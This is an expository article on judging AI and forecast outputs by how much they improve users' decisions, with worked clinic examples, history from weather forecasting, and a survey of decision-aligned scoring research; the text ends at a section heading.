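# Measuring whether AI outputs help people make better decisions

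## What it means for an output to serve a decision

Decision usefulness is how much an AI system's output improves the decisions of the person using it. The output may be the probability that a patient will return to hospital, a yes-or-no alert, a ranking of job applicants or a written answer to a question. Developers mostly evaluate such outputs by counting correct answers or measuring how far predicted numbers fell from observed ones. These methods measure predictive quality, which is how closely outputs match what happened, regardless of how anyone uses them. They do not show whether anyone acted differently because of the output, or whether the different action turned out better.

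The problem is older than AI. Barron and Targett (1986), in *Sales Forecasting, Market Research and the Value of Information*, wrote that forecasting experts do not always know enough about how managers use their forecasts, and so tend to focus on accuracy at the expense of usefulness. Meteorologists had been debating the same problem since the 1880s, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them. The formulas come from statistical decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty) and economics.

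### The decision problem and the value of information

A decision problem consists of a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a payoff for each pair of action and state. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is by the decision-maker's own objective, and a loss is a negative payoff. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of a traveller deciding whether to book a flight. The actions are to book or not to book, and the state is whether the flight will be late. The traveller sees a signal, which consists of facts about the flight (route, carrier, recent delays) and a model's prediction. The payoff is lowest when the traveller books a flight that turns out late.

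Before seeing the signal, the traveller has a prior probability of delay, which is how often such flights run late. After seeing it, the traveller uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise the prior into a posterior probability. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff under the posterior.

The baseline decision is what the decision-maker would do without the AI output. For an ideal decision-maker it is the action with the highest expected payoff under the prior. Write $a$ for an action, $\theta$ for a state, $u(a,\theta)$ for the payoff, $p(\theta)$ for the prior, $v$ for the output and $q(\theta \mid v)$ for the posterior. The value of the information in the output is then

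$$\text{VOI} = \sum_v \Pr(v)\,\max_a \sum_\theta q(\theta \mid v)\,u(a,\theta) \;-\; \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(a,\theta).$$

The first term is the average payoff when the decision-maker picks the best action for each possible output, weighted by how often each output occurs. The second term is the payoff of the best single action chosen without seeing the output. If the same action is best for every output, the two terms are equal and the information has no value, however accurate it is.

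Economists have measured this quantity in several ways. As *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* recounts, Schlaifer in 1959 used the expected gain in money, which suits people who are indifferent to risk. For people who care about risk, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) used the expected gain in utility, and Howard (1967) used the highest price a person should pay for the information.

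The value of information can never be negative, because an ideal user can always disregard the output. Real users may follow a poor output, or misread a good one. Decision value, the expected payoff with the AI output minus the expected payoff of the baseline decision, therefore refers to what people actually do:

$$\text{decision value} = \mathbb{E}\,u(a_v,\theta) - \mathbb{E}\,u(a_0,\theta),$$

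where $a_v$ is the action the person takes on seeing output $v$ and $a_0$ is the baseline decision. It equals the value of information when the person acts ideally both with the output and without it, and it can fall below zero.

Both formulas use expectations, so a decision can be good even if it turns out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues argue that experimenters should compare each choice with the best response to the information the participant had, and that participants must know how they will be scored. Otherwise participants guess at different goals, and researchers can't tell a bad decision from a good one made for a different goal. Of the 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions they checked against this standard, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.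 Only 10 of those 39 had given participants a well-defined decision problem in at least one condition.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10 of a clinic's 100 patients are ill, and a doctor must decide which patients to refer to a specialist. A missed illness causes 9 units of harm, a needless referral causes 1, and a correct decision causes none. Model A flags nobody. Model B flags 9 of the 10 ill patients and 20 of the 90 healthy ones.

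| Policy | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients referred | Accuracy | Total cost | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90 | 0 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| Follow model A | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90 | 0 |
| Follow model B | 1 | 20 | 79% | 29 | 61 |
| Follow a perfect model | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 90 |

Without a model, the doctor's lowest possible loss is 90 units, which results from referring either everyone or no one. Model A adds no value because it reproduces one of these policies. Model B makes 21 mistakes, compared with model A's 10, but reduces the loss by 61 units.

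Model B reduces the expected loss by sorting patients into groups that call for different decisions. Referral is better when the expected loss from missing an illness exceeds the expected loss from a needless referral, that is, when $9p > 1 - p$, which means a probability of illness $p$ above 10%. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Before the model runs, every patient has a 10% chance of being ill, exactly at the threshold. Afterwards, a flagged patient has a 31% chance (9 in 29) and an unflagged patient a 1.4% chance (1 in 71), so the doctor has a reason to refer only the flagged patients.

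The ranking depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a needless referral. If they are equally bad, referring nobody gives a loss of 10 and following model B gives a loss of 21, so a doctor who always follows the model does worse by 11. An ideal doctor would notice that a flagged patient's 31% chance of illness is below the new threshold of 50%, ignore the flags, and do no worse than by referring nobody. The value of information is therefore zero, while the decision value of always following the model is minus 11. Following model B beats both referring everyone and referring nobody as long as a missed illness is between about 2.2 and 70 times as bad as a needless referral.

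A perfect model would save 90, so model B achieves 61/90, or 68%, of the possible saving. Weather services use the same scale. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives a forecast 0 if acting on it is worth as much as acting on long-run weather frequencies, 1 if it is worth as much as acting on a perfect forecast, and less than 0 if it leads to worse decisions than the long-run frequencies. The paper applies the scale to forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. The single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had no value for users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss they prevented. The centre's ensemble forecast, which runs the weather model many times to estimate a probability, was valuable to a much wider range of users.

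### Quality and value in weather forecasting

A model can score well while flagging nobody, as a famous case from tornado forecasting shows. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed another 23 tornadoes. His accuracy was 96.6% because it included all the correct "no tornado" forecasts. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out within two months that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%.

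Critics then proposed better scores, which disagreed. On the same forecasts, Gilbert's measure, which subtracts the hits expected by chance, gave 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes forecast minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm, and got 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.142. A farmer or a town can't tell from any of these scores whether to heed the forecasts. To decide that, they need to compare the losses from each kind of error. Suppose a timely warning averts the whole loss, and only misses and false alarms cause any. Acting on Finley's forecasts then beats never taking shelter if a missed tornado causes more than about 2.6 times the loss of a false alarm. Almost any town would put the ratio far higher, so the forecasts were probably worth having, even though they were less accurate than a constant "no". Above a ratio of about 117,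 a town would do better still to shelter all the time.

Nichols came close to the modern definition in 1890. Nichols argued that to find the value of the Signal Service's forecasts, one must compare the gains and losses of people who act on them with those the same people would have had using ordinary weather lore. Nichols also saw that a tornado warning is justified at a lower probability than a rain forecast, because much more depends on it. Murphy credited Nichols with a basic concept that many meteorologists still had not grasped a century later.

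Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who did most to develop the subject, put the distinction in its standard form. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness:

- Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. A forecaster who privately thinks rain has a 30% chance but announces 60%, so that nobody gets caught without an umbrella, is inconsistent.
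- Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened.
- Value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision-makers gain by using the forecasts.

On this account, a forecast gains value only by influencing what somebody does. Murphy added that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may fall as measured quality rises if the measure captures only one of quality's many aspects.

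Meteorologists have since collected cases in which a forecast's quality and its value differ. The online guide *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. It also describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. Most standard measures give the model a poor score, yet a forecaster writing a public bulletin may find it very useful. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks imagine a service whose forecasts are always wrong, so that an intelligent user benefits by preparing for the opposite.

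They admit that this last case is contrived, and offer a more ordinary one. A service can catch a larger share of events by predicting the event more often. Its accuracy improves if measured by that share, but users who suffer from false alarms are worse off. Averages can hide similar differences. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) compare a forecaster who misses the temperature by 1 degree ten times with one who is exactly right nine times and 10 degrees out once. Both have a mean error of 1 degree, although most users would probably prefer the first. Squaring the errors before averaging separates the two forecasters (1 degree against 3.16 after taking the root), but this relies on a different assumption about how much harm large errors do.

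Quality still matters. Doswell and Brooks themselves think forecasts are unlikely to become more valuable to most users when accuracy, by any reasonable measure, declines. The reversals arise when a single number summarizes the whole pattern of right and wrong outputs and weights errors differently from the user, as accuracy does in the clinic.

### The common scores

Accuracy is one of four terms often used for predictive quality in evaluations of AI systems. It is the share of outputs that are correct. When an event is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how well the model handles the cases where the event doesn't occur.

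Discrimination is the ability to tell cases with the event from cases without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. Ties count as half. Model A, which gives every patient the same prediction, has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, while model B has an AUROC of 0.84.

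Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a model assigns a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to be ill. Neither discrimination nor calibration is sufficient for value. If 10% of a clinic's patients are ill, a model that assigns every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but gives the doctor no information beyond the base rate. If model B assigned 5% to the flagged patients and 1% to the rest, it would keep its AUROC of 0.84, but a doctor who took the figures at face value and referred only patients above 10% would refer nobody, so the 61 units would be lost.

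A proper scoring rule is a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) gives squared error as an example. Such a rule protects Murphy's consistency, since a forecaster cannot expect to gain by reporting anything other than an honest judgement. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) explains how almost any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule. The rule selects the action that would be best if the reported probabilities were true, then scores the forecaster by the loss that action incurs. For the clinic, it treats every report above 10% as a referral and every report below 10% as a decision not to refer. Reports of 11% and 95% receive the same score because the doctor refers the patient in both cases.

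### What a correct output still needs

Between a correct output and a better result stand four conditions, and the clinic shows how each can fail.

The evaluation has to weight errors as the user does. Accuracy gives a missed illness the same weight as a needless referral, so it ranks model A above model B. A score such as net benefit avoids this when the decision threshold is known, because it weights false positives by the odds at that threshold.

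The model must also predict the quantity on which the choice depends. If the specialist can do nothing for the patients whom model B correctly identifies as ill, the doctor needed a prediction of who would benefit from a referral instead. Farmers face the same problem with hail. Doswell and Brooks note that a warning of severe thunderstorms generally comes less than an hour ahead, when little can save the crop. Farmers can still decide whether to buy hail insurance, and for that they need to know how often hail falls in their district over the years.

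The output also has to add something to what the user already knows. A doctor who would have referred the same 29 patients unaided has a baseline cost of 29, so model B has no value to that doctor. H. H. Clayton raised this point in 1891, when he asked how much a forecast added to what an average person could tell by looking at the sky. Researchers can measure what an output adds by using the rational benchmark, which is the best expected payoff an ideal user could get from the available information.

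Finally, the user has to act well on the output. Hullman and colleagues distinguish between failing to extract the relevant information from a display and failing to choose the best action given the information extracted. Either failure can lead to worse decisions. If the doctor accepts all of model B's flags except those for three of the nine ill patients, who look healthy to the doctor, the clinic misses four illnesses instead of one. The total cost rises from 29 to 56, and the model's decision value falls from 61 to 34, although its output has not changed.

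## The decisions that general-purpose scores assume

A developer who releases a risk model usually doesn't know who will use it or what losses their errors will cause. Developers commonly report a general-purpose score, such as log loss or the Brier score, that doesn't require them to specify those losses. For yes-or-no events, these scores still assume them, because under mild conditions every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of decision losses over all possible decision thresholds. The weights show which users the score represents, and changing them can reverse the ranking of two models.

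### Scores as averages over thresholds

We can scale the costs of a needless referral and a missed illness to add up to 1, so that a needless referral costs $c$ and a missed illness costs $1-c$. The decision threshold is then $c$. For example, the clinic's costs of 1 and 9 become 0.1 and 0.9, so its threshold is 10%.

Now suppose a model gives a patient the probability $p$, and users with every possible threshold act on it. If the patient is ill, the users with thresholds of $p$ or higher miss the illness, and each loses $1-c$. If the patient is healthy, the users with thresholds below $p$ make a needless referral, and each loses $c$. With weight $w(c)$ on users whose threshold is $c$, the weighted loss is

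$$\ell(p,\text{ill})=\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad \ell(p,\text{healthy})=\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

Each choice of $w$ produces a score. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) traces this representation to Savage (1971), Schervish (1989) and other statisticians, and credits Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) with the weights for three familiar scores.

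| Score | Loss if ill | Loss if healthy | Weight $w(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | $(1-p)^2$ | $p^2$ | 2 at every threshold |
| Log loss | $-\ln p$ | $-\ln(1-p)$ | $1/(c(1-c))$ |
| Accuracy, counted as errors | 1 if $p \le 0.5$ | 1 if $p > 0.5$ | all at $c = 0.5$ |

Integration confirms the weights. With $w = 2$, the first integral is $2\int_p^1(1-c)\,dc = (1-p)^2$ and the second is $2\int_0^p c\,dc = p^2$. With $w = 1/(c(1-c))$, the factor $1-c$ cancels in the first integral, leaving $\int_p^1 dc/c = -\ln p$, and the factor $c$ cancels in the second, leaving $-\ln(1-p)$. For accuracy, only the users at 50% count, and multiplying their loss of 0.5 by a weight of 2 gives a loss of 1 per error.

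The Brier score therefore gives all thresholds equal weight. Half of that weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which suit users who would rather miss an illness than make a needless referral. Only a tenth falls on thresholds of 10% or less, the range that includes the clinic's threshold.

The weight log loss gives a decision threshold grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Log loss weights cost ratios evenly on a logarithmic scale, so users who consider a miss 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm get as much total weight as users who consider it 1 to 10 times as bad. Someone with a ratio of 10,000 will act on nearly every case whatever the model predicts.

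Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. Their definition covers weight on a single point, unbounded weight on extremes where a trivial policy is good enough, and an even spread. Including the even spread is a judgement about applications, since such a weighting is not absurd in itself. It does describe medicine badly, because a missed disease usually does much more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

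### Ten patients and two models

Suppose one of ten patients is ill. Model A gives all ten a 5% risk. Model B gives the ill patient 15%, four of the healthy patients 40% and the other five 2%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0925 | 0.136 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.346 | 0.404 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cost at a 10% threshold | 9 | 4 |

Model A has a better Brier score and log loss than model B, and the same accuracy. But a doctor with a 10% threshold who follows model A refers nobody and misses the ill patient, for a loss of 9. If the doctor follows model B, they refer the ill patient and four healthy ones, for a loss of 4. Referring nobody and referring everyone also each give a loss of 9, so the decision value is zero for model A and 5 for model B.

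Repeating the calculation at every threshold shows which thresholds account for the scores' results. The losses below are totals for the ten patients, scaled so that one error of each type adds up to a loss of 1.

| Threshold $c$ | Missed illness relative to needless referral | Cost with A | Cost with B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2% | more than 49 times as bad | $9c$ | $9c$ | tie |
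| 2% to 5% | 19 to 49 times | $9c$ | $4c$ | B |
| 5% to 15% | 5.7 to 19 times | $1-c$ | $4c$ | B |
| 15% to 40% | 1.5 to 5.7 times | $1-c$ | $1+3c$ | A |
| above 40% | less than 1.5 times | $1-c$ | $1-c$ | tie |

Model B is better for users with thresholds between 2% and 15%. Model A is better for users between 15% and 40%, because model B leads them to refer four healthy patients and still miss the ill one. In the average Brier score, users below 15% contribute 0.011 in favour of B and users above 15% contribute 0.055 in favour of A, so A scores better by 0.044. For log loss, the contributions are 0.081 and 0.139. These are closer in proportion because log loss puts more weight on low thresholds, but A still scores better.

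Both models are poor, whereas a model that reported the true probabilities would be expected to come first whatever the weights. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) illustrates this with three simulated forecasts of a quantity. The forecast that matches the true distribution comes first on both a general score and a measure of downstream results. The other two, one centred too low and one centred too high and too spread out, swap second and third place between the two measures. Since all real models are imperfect to some degree, developers are nearly always choosing among forecasts whose order can change with the measure.

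### The decision-alignment criterion

Schneider and colleagues turn the threshold average into a test that they can apply to any score. They start from a family of decision problems that differ in one parameter $\theta$, such as the threshold or the number of candidates to select. A score $M$ is decision-aligned with the family if there are non-negative weights $w(\theta)$ and a strictly increasing function $h$ such that

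$$h\big(M(f,y)\big)=\int L_\theta(f,y)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

for every list of predictions $f$. Here $y$ is the list of outcomes, which stays fixed, and $L_\theta$ is the loss of a user with parameter $\theta$ who takes the predictions at face value and acts on them. The function $h$ may differ from one list of outcomes to another, but the weights may not. The paper calls the weights a prior, because they work like a belief about which user will turn up.

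Equivalently, a score is decision-aligned if and only if it ranks any two sets of predictions in the same order as their weighted average losses, and ties them exactly when those losses tie. Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy all meet this condition for yes-or-no decisions, with the weights given above.

Expected calibration error cannot represent a decision-maker's total loss. To compute the error, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), measures the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. A decision-maker's total loss is a sum over cases, so changing one patient's prediction has the same effect on it whatever the model predicts for everyone else. But the effect of that change on calibration error depends on the other predictions in the same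 bin.

Suppose four patients fall in the 20 to 30% bin and one of them is ill, so the observed frequency is 25%. A healthy patient's prediction rises from 22% to 28%. If the other three predictions are 26%, the bin average rises from 25% to 26.5%, and calibration error rises from 0 to 0.015. If the other three are 24%, the average rises from 23.5% to 25%, and the error falls from 0.015 to 0. The change can only harm decisions, because users with thresholds between 22% and 28% now refer a healthy patient. No weighting of users can reproduce a score that sometimes improves after such a change. Schneider and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs with maximum calibration error, which uses the worst bin instead of the average, and with two scores that test whether a model's most uncertain predictions are most often wrong.

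Calibration error still matters for decisions. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, describe a result from Hu and Wu (2024) that limits how much users can lose by taking predictions at face value instead of acting on the observed frequency behind each prediction. If no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes, this loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. A low calibration error therefore limits the harm from trusting the stated probabilities, but it can't rank models by usefulness.

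### Selecting a few cases and abstaining

Many users select a fixed number of cases instead of applying a threshold. A recommender system shows a few items from a large catalogue, and a clinic with five free appointments gives them to five patients. In this top-$k$ selection, the user takes the $k$ cases with the highest predictions. Schneider and colleagues measure the payoff by the share of the selected cases that turn out positive.

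None of the seven classification scores they examined is decision-aligned with this family, whatever the weights on $k$. Their proof uses a group in which nobody is ill. Every selection then has a payoff of zero, so all sets of predictions should tie. Yet the Brier score is 1/16 if a model predicts a 25% chance of illness for everyone and 9/16 if it predicts 75%. The score changes with the level of the predictions, even though the selection depends only on their order.

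In the ten-patient example, which model is better for the clinic depends on $k$, even though the predictions and their Brier scores stay the same. Model B ranks the ill patient fifth, behind the four healthy patients at 40%. Model A gives all ten patients the same prediction, so the clinic has to draw lots. With five appointments, the clinic is certain to see the ill patient if it uses model B and has a 50% chance if it uses model A. With four appointments, it is certain to miss the ill patient if it uses model B and has a 40% chance of seeing them if it uses model A.

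The results are similar for forecasts of quantities. Schneider and colleagues consider a user who receives a forecast with a mean and a variance, and who can either act on the mean and lose the squared error, or abstain (by passing the case to an expert, for example) and lose a fixed amount $\lambda$. The best policy is to abstain when the forecast variance exceeds $\lambda$. Mean squared error doesn't depend on the forecast variance, so it matches the user's losses only if $\lambda$ is infinite and the user never abstains. Log loss for a bell-shaped forecast corresponds to a weighting over $\lambda$, if the variances and $\lambda$ stay above some minimum. The weights are proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, so they are concentrated on users who lose very little by abstaining.

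### Scores with chosen weights

If every aligned score weights decisions in some way, an evaluator can choose the weights openly. Schneider and colleagues propose prior-weighted utility metrics, which apply the integral above to a stated family of decisions with stated weights. Every such score is decision-aligned by construction and also proper. The evaluator picks the kind of decision, works out the plausible range of its parameter, uses one fact about the domain to set where the weights peak, and spreads the weights more widely the less certain that fact is.

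For yes-or-no decisions, the paper uses a Beta(2, 10) distribution over thresholds, which peaks at 10%. Its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 3.3%, 14.8% and 36.4%, which correspond to a miss being about 29, 5.8 and 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. For top-$k$ selection, the paper gives the most weight to choosing the top 1% of cases.

Such a score still describes a population and can be wrong for one of its members. On the ten patients, the Beta(2, 10) weights give model A an average loss of 0.076 and model B 0.098, so A again scores better. The weights peak at the clinic's threshold, but about half the weight is on thresholds above 15%, where B does worse. If the weights covered only thresholds between 5% and 15%, B would score better.

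Schneider and colleagues tested how well different scores identify useful models. They trained ten classification models and ten regression models, ranging from linear methods to neural networks, on five public datasets each, and repeated the process 100 times. Each time, they ranked the models by score and by payoff and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The new scores agreed best with the payoffs they were built for. For top-$k$ selection and abstention, most conventional scores showed little or no agreement with payoff.

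The new scores had an advantage in this test because the researchers drew the users' thresholds and other parameters from the same distributions they had used as weights. In a second round, they removed part of this advantage by moving the peak of the users' thresholds from 10% to 20%, 50% and then 90% while leaving the score unchanged. The score's agreement with payoffs fell slightly, but it stayed among the best even at 90%. Accuracy did much better once the thresholds centred on 50%, as expected from its implied weighting.

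Three case studies used payoffs that the researchers had not designed. In the first, a Belgian wind farm offers electricity a day ahead and can lose money if it produces more or less than it offered, so it may do better to abstain when the forecast is uncertain. The models learned from data for June to November 2024, and the researchers calculated what the farm would have earned with each in December. At 11 pm one night, most of the models led to a loss-making bid, while linear regression gave a forecast uncertain enough for the farm to abstain.

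Across 100 resamplings of the December days, the two prior-weighted scores each had a median tau of 0.16 with earnings. The median was 0.09 for mean squared error, −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for expected calibration error. A tau of 0.16 means that the score and the earnings put about 58% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The middle 90% of results ran from −0.16 to 0.38 for one prior-weighted score and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the other. The paper describes this as stable positive alignment, but both ranges include zero, and the data cover one wind farm for one month. The result is stronger evidence against log loss and calibration error, which tended to put the models in the wrong order, than for the prior-weighted scores.

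The other two studies concern lending. In credit approval, a default costs the bank 75% of the credit line and wrongly refusing a customer loses the profit, so every customer has a different threshold. The prior-weighted score for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the bank's payoff over two datasets, even though the thresholds in one dataset were far from the weights the score assumes. In peer-to-peer lending, where an investor with a budget of 15,000 funds the most promising loans until the money runs out, the top-$k$ score came second.

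### Learning the weights from results

Choosing weights takes some knowledge of the users' costs. Shahroudi and colleagues learn the weights from records of how decisions turned out. Their method applies to forecasts of quantities, and it starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This score takes every yes-or-no question of the form "will the quantity be at most $z$?" and adds up the Brier scores over all $z$:

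$$\text{CRPS}(P,y)=\int \big(P(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $P(z)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the integrand by a weight $w(z)$ makes some levels of the quantity count more. A shop that loses most when demand is unusually high would want large weights there. These weights apply to outcomes, whereas the weights $w(c)$ apply to users' thresholds.

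The method trains a neural network to stretch the scale on which both forecast and outcome are measured, which has the same effect as weighting. It then computes the CRPS on the stretched scale and applies a linear adjustment. Training minimizes the squared difference between the adjusted score and the decision's result, using cases that were not used to train the forecasting model. The researchers prove that, among transformations of this form, only a one-to-one stretch combined with an increasing linear adjustment keeps a score proper. Without this restriction, the network could produce a score that rewards dishonest forecasts.

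In the first test, the researchers generated the downstream results from weights they had chosen, and the network recovered those weights almost perfectly. The second test used real data on tuna. Each month a seafood distributor decides how much to buy before knowing the demand, earns the selling price on what it sells, and pays to store what is left over. On the test data, averaged over two subsets, Kendall's tau between score and profit was 0.15 for the ordinary CRPS and 0.73 for the learned score. The learned score also reduced the average gap between score and profit from 2.18 million to 0.64 million euros, but this comparison is less informative because the ordinary CRPS was not meant to be an amount of money.

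The gain in rank agreement is large, though it comes from one dataset and a simplified decision in which no stock carries over from month to month. The method also needs many recorded results, and Shahroudi and colleagues warn that a learned score may fail on new cases if those records are unrepresentative. Anyone with such records could instead compare models directly by the profit they produce, but the researchers argue that running the downstream task for every candidate model can be slow and expensive, and that a learned score is a faster and less expensive substitute. It suits a company that tests many forecasting models for one purpose, but not a developer who doesn't know who its users will be and so has no results to learn from.

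### Comparing two models across all decisions

Feng and colleagues consider a provider that has several models, serves many users and doesn't know their payoffs. They define the informativeness gap between two models as the largest advantage in expected payoff that one has over the other in any decision problem. They count only problems in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes, since otherwise raising the stakes could make the gap arbitrarily large. They also assume, again, that users take the predictions at face value.

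There are infinitely many decision problems, but the calculation needs only one curve per model. With $n$ cases, predictions $p_i$, and outcomes $y_i$ equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, the curve reduces to

$$G(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{p_i\le t\}.$$

This is the average amount that a user with threshold $t$ saves by following the model instead of acting on every case. The user leaves alone the cases with predictions of $t$ or less. Each of these saves the cost of a false alarm, $t$, if the event doesn't occur, and loses $1-t$ if it does. The informativeness gap of model A over model B is then

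$$2\max_t\,\big[G_A(t)-G_B(t)\big],$$

twice the largest vertical distance by which A's curve rises above B's. The factor of 2 appears because the permitted payoffs allow stakes twice as large as costs that add up to 1. Checking single thresholds is enough even for users with more than two actions, since any decision problem about a yes-or-no event breaks down into threshold decisions.

For the ten patients, model A's advantage is largest just below a threshold of 40%, where it saves 0.16 more per patient than model B, a gap of 0.32. Model B's advantage is largest at a threshold of 5%, where it saves 0.075 more per patient than model A, a gap of 0.15. The better model therefore depends on the user's threshold, and the two gaps show how much each kind of user could lose by choosing the wrong one.

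Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that when two models are perfectly calibrated and one curve is nowhere below the other, the model with the higher curve is at least as good in every decision problem. Feng and colleagues extend the comparison to miscalibrated models, which can also dominate. In their example, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 100% before 99% of the wet days and 0% before 99% of the dry ones. On the remaining days, it gives 49% when the true frequency is 51%, and 51% when the true frequency is 49%. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but at least as good as the first for every user.

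The researchers applied the measure to four language models, all since superseded: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models forecast ten kinds of event concerning rain and the price of Bitcoin, and comparing every pair of models on each kind gave 60 comparisons. In more than 80% of these, one model was at most about 0.05 behind the other in every decision problem. In essentially all of them, one model was at most 0.1 behind, and in nearly 60% the other model could fall behind by more than 0.1, which made the first model the clear choice.

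On one of the rain questions, Gemini had the better Brier score (0.232 against 0.252) and Qwen had the better calibration error (0.358 against 0.365). Gemini's largest advantage was 0.215, at a threshold of 65%, and Qwen's largest advantage was 0.082, at 23%. The paper concludes that Gemini is the better choice, which is reasonable for a provider that wants to limit the worst loss of any user. But the curves cross near 50%, and a user who takes precautions at a 23% chance of rain would still do better with Qwen.

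On a Bitcoin question, ChatGPT and Gemini had almost the same results on both ordinary scores, with Brier scores of 0.283 and 0.284, while the gaps were 0.118 in Gemini's favour and 0.042 in ChatGPT's. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than either model's. Comparing two models can therefore show which is more useful without showing that either is worth using.

Feng and colleagues also tested six standard recalibration methods, which adjust a trained model's probabilities to bring them closer to observed frequencies. Temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by the same factor, made nearly half of the model-and-event combinations worse by more than 0.05 for some decision problem. Histogram binning, which replaces the predictions in each bin with the frequency observed there, did the same to roughly 30%. Several methods did this harm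 even where they reduced calibration error. An adjustment can improve average agreement with observed frequencies while moving a group of cases to the wrong side of some user's threshold. Temperature scaling did less harm when the researchers added a penalty for lost informativeness to its fitting.

### When the developer does not know the costs

The main defence of general-purpose scores is that a developer can't know every user's costs. Shahroudi and colleagues make this point about weather forecasting, where nobody building a model can foresee all its uses. This is true, and it is a good reason not to judge a widely used model at a single threshold, as net benefit does.

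Log loss and the Brier score both build in assumptions about costs, so they can't be defended as neutral. A developer who ranks models by Brier score alone gives a user who acts only above a 90% probability the same weight as one who acts above 10%. Not knowing the costs doesn't justify equal weighting, and in medicine or lending most people could name a better weighting.

Proper scores and accuracy do assume particular costs for errors, but an unrealistic weighting of those costs picks the wrong model only if the models' cost curves cross. If one model has a lower expected cost at every threshold, it ranks first under every weighting, and the developer needs no information about users to choose it. The language-model tests suggest that many pairs of models come close to this. Expected calibration error corresponds to no set of costs, so ranking models by it is harder to defend than ranking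 them by log loss.

Choosing the weights also creates a risk that fixed scores avoid. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a badly or strategically chosen prior could shift rankings towards certain models without users noticing. They recommend publishing the weights, trying plausible alternatives and reporting the new scores alongside the conventional ones. Trying alternatives matters because their own Beta(2, 10) weighting looks suitable for the clinic but still selects the wrong model.

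A developer can also leave the weighting to the user by publishing the loss at each threshold. Ehm and colleagues proposed such plots, called Murphy diagrams, in 2016. Ranking models is harder with these plots than with a single number, but users need only a rough idea of how much worse one kind of error is than the other to read them. A clinic that considers a missed illness between 6 and 49 times as bad as a needless referral can choose model B without settling on an exact figure.

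## Scoring a model on one known decision

A hospital that adopts a model for a single purpose usually knows which action the model will prompt and has some idea of how bad each kind of error would be. It can therefore score the model on that decision instead of averaging over the decisions of hypothetical users. The standard score for this in medicine is net benefit. Weather forecasters use a closely related score, and engineers who feed predictions into route planners or production schedules use regret.

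### From costs to a threshold

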